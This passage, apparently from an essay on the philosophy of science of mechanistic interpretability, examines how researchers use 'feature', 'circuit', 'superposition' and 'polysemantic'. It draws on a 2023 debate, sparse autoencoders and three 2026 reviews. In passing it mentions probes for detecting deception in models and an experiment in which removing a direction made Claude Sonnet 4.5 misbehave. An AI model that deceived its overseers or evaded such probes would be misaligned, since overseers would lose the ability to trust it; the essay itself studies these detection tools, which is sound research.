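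Marks also reported that two dictionaries trained from different random starting points on the same model had a similarity above 0.95, on a scale where 1 means every entry has an exact match. Paulo and Belrose later found that only 42% of entries were shared, although they used larger dictionaries and a stricter matching method.

This exchange fits Galison's idea of a trading zone quite well, because people who disagreed about whether superposition exists could still suggest experiments to one another and accept the results. It also shows how little one can infer about agreement from a joint paper. Neither Bushnaq nor Nanda gave up their position in the thread, and both later co-authored *Open Problems*, whose wording doesn't require them to agree about what the model's variables are. Bushnaq's work on parameter decomposition starts from much the same objection.

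### Whether induction heads exist

The conversation above those comments went less well. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned Nanda about what the field had achieved, with Oliver Habryka moderating. Nanda thought models could have turned out to be an incomprehensible mess, and cited induction heads and a French-detecting neuron as evidence that they had not.

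One of the critics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* replied that induction heads don't exist, at least if the name means heads that "are well explained by the hypothesis that they do induction". The critic doubted that helping to continue repeated sequences accounts for most of what these heads do, though nobody disputed that some heads do help with this.

To measure how much an explanation accounts for, one can replace a head with a short program that does only what the explanation describes, and see how well the model still predicts text. The share explained is

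(*L*₀ − *L*ₑ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

where *L* is the loss of the intact model, *L*₀ is its loss when the head always outputs its average, and *L*ₑ is its loss when the program stands in for the head. If these are 2.00, 2.10 and 2.085, the program recovers 0.015 of the 0.10 that the head contributes, or 15%. The participants guessed that a program for strict induction would recover about 10–20%, and one of them said that Redwood's own experiments gave similar results.

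Nanda could accept this figure of 15% because he used "induction head" to name a recurring pattern, and the heads could also do other things or perform several variants of induction. The critics thought 15% was far too little because they took calling something an induction head as a claim to have explained it.

They treated the French neuron the same way. A critic suggested it might do "something inexplicable", but only when the text is in French. Models have several such neurons, and it would be odd if they all did the same thing. One could test this by predicting the neuron's value from the explanation and subtracting the prediction from the real value. If the model still gets useful information from the remainder, then "detects French" is an incomplete description of what the neuron does. Nanda agreed that the neuron probably has a more specific role, and that the original study had covered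 only one collection of text.

"Circuit" caused a similar problem, which Nanda and a critic resolved in a few lines by separating two senses of the word. Nanda had proposed looking for a small subgraph that preserves most of a model's performance on a task. The critic objected that finding the heads that matter is different from explaining what they do. Nanda agreed that a subgraph becomes an explanation only when researchers can say what its nodes and connections mean, and the critic replied that this was the whole objection.

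They could not agree on how much of a model's performance an explanation has to cover. The critics wanted about 99%. Suppose a predictor that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7, an older model has 2.1 and a newer one has 2. By the formula above, the older model "explains" 4.9/5, or 98%, of the newer one's performance, although it lacks everything that makes the newer one more capable. An explanation that covers 90% might therefore leave out all the abilities that worry safety researchers. The critics roughly estimated that anything below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

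Nanda found this compelling but had two replies. The safety-relevant difference between two models may come from a few important places where one gets the answer right and the other doesn't, and researchers could study those places directly. The test itself may also cause some of the missing performance, because replacing a head puts the rest of the network in an unfamiliar state. A critic saw no reason to blame the test when the explanation might be wrong. Nanda's best example, a head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating words, reached 77% with a loose description of what it does and 30–40% with a more specific one.

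Shah and Wentworth continued this part of the argument in the comments. Wentworth advised studying whatever an explanation leaves out until the explanation covers 99%. Shah answered that researchers had tried this, and that reaching 99% meant including a large fraction of the model in the circuit. Shah thought this probably meant that models really are messy. Wentworth expected researchers to find something simpler with better methods.

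The physicists Galison studied disagreed about what mass is but agreed on which theories a given measurement would count against. Nanda and the critics agreed on the measurements but not on what would count as a good result, so each side could accept a figure of 15% without changing its opinion. At the end, the participants regretted that they had not reached a consensus or even identified their main disagreement.

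### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

The most productive case of sharing a word came when researchers turned an idea from one toy model into a tool that many groups now use. Greenspan and colleagues present this as an example for theorists to follow. The toy model, by Elhage and colleagues, drew on compressed sensing, which also gave researchers the idea of using dictionary learning to recover features from superposition.

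Greenspan and colleagues put the time from the toy model to mainstream use of sparse autoencoders at under a year. That is slightly too short if one counts the thirteen months from September 2022 to *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, but Sharkey and two colleagues outside Anthropic had already posted early results in December 2022. The idea spread quickly between groups without their having to settle the definition of a feature first.

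Two kinds of evidence persuaded people that sparse autoencoders worked on language models. The autoencoders compressed activations more efficiently than older methods or randomly chosen directions. Many of their entries also seemed to have a single clear meaning, based on human inspection and automatic scoring with language models.

Efficiency and ease of interpretation thus replaced the toy model's known list of features. According to Greenspan and colleagues, "feature" changed meaning at the same time, from a true direction in the input data to a dictionary entry. People who used the same word for both could easily think that success at the later task confirmed the earlier theory.

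They also complain that researchers treat "monosemantic" and "interpretable" as equivalent. A direction might represent exactly one thing that makes no sense to people, and people may understand a component with several meanings if they know which meaning applies in each context, as readers do with the word "bank". Their other complaints are the familiar ones about autoencoders, such as the lack of a single correct dictionary.

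Greenspan and colleagues themselves use the word "superposition" loosely. They describe it in one place as having more features than directions in activation space, and in another as having more features than neurons. Read literally, the first description would require more than infinitely many features, since even a two-dimensional space has infinitely many directions. The second doesn't fit the basic toy model, whose hidden layer has no neurons in Elhage and colleagues' strict sense. Neither description is likely to confuse anyone who has seen five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, an example researchers seem to agree on more firmly than any definition.

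The story is a strong case of a trading zone, because groups exchanged a model and then a tool while disagreeing about what the tool finds. Its success is good evidence that the word "superposition" helped people work together, but much weaker evidence that the theory behind it is true of language models. Greenspan and colleagues want physicists and safety researchers to repeat the process with renormalisation, and suggest describing the problems in "a more neutral language" so both groups can follow.

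### Three reviews from 2026

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Nanda, estimated that the field had grown in five years from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Many newcomers learn the vocabulary from reviews, and three reviews from 2026 give it somewhat different meanings.

The long survey by Barez and colleagues shares two authors, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, with *Open Problems*. There are also two shorter surveys. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) covers uses in alignment, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) connects the field with systems that reason by explicit rules.

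| | Barez and colleagues | Naseem | Sawant and Krejčí |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is polysemantic | A neuron that affects the model's behaviour in connection with several concepts | A feature represented by a combination of neurons | A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated concepts |
| What superposition is | A hypothesis about large language models | A hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons | A strategy that models often use to fit many features into few dimensions |
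| What a circuit is | A part of the network that carries out a task, with heads or features as nodes | A subgraph that implements a specific algorithmic function | A subnetwork responsible for a behaviour, and also one of two parts of an attention head |

Naseem's entry for polysemanticity is the most surprising. In the two-neuron example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents only computer code. Most authors would say that this feature has one meaning and that the neurons representing it are polysemantic. By Naseem's definition, the feature itself is polysemantic because it takes two neurons to represent it. Nearly every useful feature in a sparse autoencoder would then be polysemantic, although researchers train autoencoders to get features with one meaning. Elsewhere Naseem writes of polysemantic neurons and monosemantic dictionary features in the usual way, so the definition is probably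 a slip, but a newcomer who learned the word from it would misread most other papers.

Sawant and Krejčí correctly use "circuit" in two senses. An attention head determines which earlier positions to read from and what information to copy from them. Anthropic researchers named the parts that do this the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit in a 2021 paper on the mathematics of transformers. Every attention head has both by design, even in a network with random weights. An induction circuit consists of several heads, each containing these two circuits, and forms only if training produces it. Context normally makes clear which sense applies, but "the model has a circuit for this" is informative only when it refers to a circuit produced by training, because that circuit might not have existed.

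The reviews also differ from earlier work on how much the terms imply. Sawant and Krejčí write that superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but omit the other causes that Lecomte and colleagues found. They call universality a fundamental premise of the field, and say that if similar networks did not form similar circuits, attempts to understand language models would be "practically doomed to failure". Olah and colleagues had thought that the study of circuits could continue even if universality were false. A reader who knew only the newer review would take evidence against universality as evidence against studying circuits at all.

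The reviews agree more on procedures. Sawant and Krejčí describe reverse engineering in the same three steps as Sharkey and colleagues: take the network apart, propose what the parts do, and test the proposals. All three reviews treat interventions on a model's activations as better evidence than correlations. The collectors and biologists studied by Star and Griesemer also found rules for handling specimens the easiest thing to share.

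### How "mechanistic" widened

The name of the field has changed as well. The participants in the 2023 dialogue defined mechanistic interpretability as a bottom-up approach that matches low-level parts, such as neurons or circuits, to parts of an algorithm that people can understand. Representation engineering starts from a high-level concept, so it falls outside this definition.

When someone in the 2023 dialogue suggested looking for neurons associated with deception, a critic answered that a simple probe would probably work better. Both sides treated the probe as a rival to mechanistic interpretability, so its success would have counted against the field. *Open Problems* (Sharkey et al., 2025), which Nanda also signed, uses the term for work on the mechanisms by which networks generalise. Its examples include some probes and representation engineering, so a successful probe for deception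 would count as one of the field's achievements.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's 2024 paper *Mechanistic?* describes this kind of confusion and distinguishes four uses of the word. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are social. "Mechanistic interpretability" may mean the community that grew up around the circuits work and AI safety, or all interpretability research, including older work on language processing whose authors have adopted the newer name.

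Saphra is now one of Barez's co-authors, and they tell the history in a similar way. Researchers in language processing and in computer vision asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but treated their work as separate until much of it came together under one name. Barez and colleagues also include work from the 1980s and 1990s in the field's history, such as attempts to extract simple state machines from recurrent networks. Those researchers were studying what we might now call circuits, but none of them used the word in this sense.

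Using the term "mechanistic interpretability" broadly helps researchers find one another's papers and publish together, but it makes claims about the whole field harder to assess. For example, Lindsey's team subtracted a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model began to misbehave. This was a success for mechanistic interpretability in the broad sense, but it gave almost no support to the bottom-up programme that Greenblatt and Shlegeris had doubted.

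### Asking researchers what they mean

Joint papers and public arguments come from people who chose to write them, and those people may not be typical. A survey would be better evidence, but no one seems to have asked AI researchers what they mean by "feature", "circuit", "superposition" or "polysemanticity" and published the answers.

Scientists who study the brain and mind have a comparable problem with "representation", and Luis Favela and Edouard Machery published a survey about it in 2023. In the survey, 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers read short scenarios about how a brain responds to a stimulus. They then judged several descriptions of what happened, such as that the brain activity represents the stimulus, is about it, or carries information about it. Favela and Machery did not ask for definitions, which people often give badly even for words they use well.

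The disciplines differed little, but researchers in all of them seemed unsure which kinds of brain activity count as representations. They preferred causal descriptions that avoided the concept of representation. Favela and Machery considered whether scientists should reform the concept or stop using it. Their result is a warning that interpretability researchers, too, could share a word, apply it in much the same way, and all be unsure what it covers, rather than agree or split into rival camps.

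The same design would suit interpretability, because many of the doubtful cases are easy to describe in a few sentences:

- A direction predicts whether a text is Arabic, but ablating it does not change the model's output. Is it a feature?
- A dictionary entry has a large effect on the output, but nobody can say what the texts that activate it have in common. Is it a feature?
- Two unrelated features share one neuron while another neuron is unused. Is this superposition?
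- A neuron keeps count of repeated steps in texts on any subject. Is it polysemantic?
- Ten attention heads can perform a task without the rest of the network, but so can a different ten. Is either group the circuit?

Varying one fact at a time would show what people's answers depend on. For example, half of the respondents could read that ablating the Arabic direction does change the output. If this changed experimental researchers' answers but not theorists', the two groups would be using "feature" differently, even if they gave the same definition. The survey would reveal less about what researchers believe models are made of, since people can sort cases the same way for different reasons. Learning about those beliefs would take separate questions, such as whether respondents expect a better autoencoder to find one correct dictionary.

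*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a 2025 paper by Iwan Williams and colleagues, argues that the field should involve philosophers throughout its research, not only once the technical work is done, to help clarify its concepts and examine its methods. The paper supports this argument with three open problems from the field's literature.

Philosophers have a distinction that would help clarify "feature". They call the physical thing that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a paper map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, "starts with S" is the content, and the probe's direction and the dictionary entry that missed "short" are two candidates for the vehicle. One content can have both a good vehicle and a poor one, but the result will seem paradoxical to someone who uses "feature" for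 both the vehicle and the content.

The 2023 argument about superposition partly supports Williams and colleagues. Bushnaq's imaginary animal-drawing model was conceptual work, and it quickly turned a quarrel about whether superposition is "real" into a question that experiments could address. But Bushnaq is an interpretability researcher, so the field can do some of this work itself. Elhage and colleagues also had a point when they advised against fixing definitions too early. If the field had insisted on an agreed meaning of "feature" in 2022, sparse autoencoders might have taken much longer to appear.

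The argument for more conceptual work is stronger when a safety decision depends on what "feature" means, as it would if a company released a model because nobody had found a feature for deception in it.
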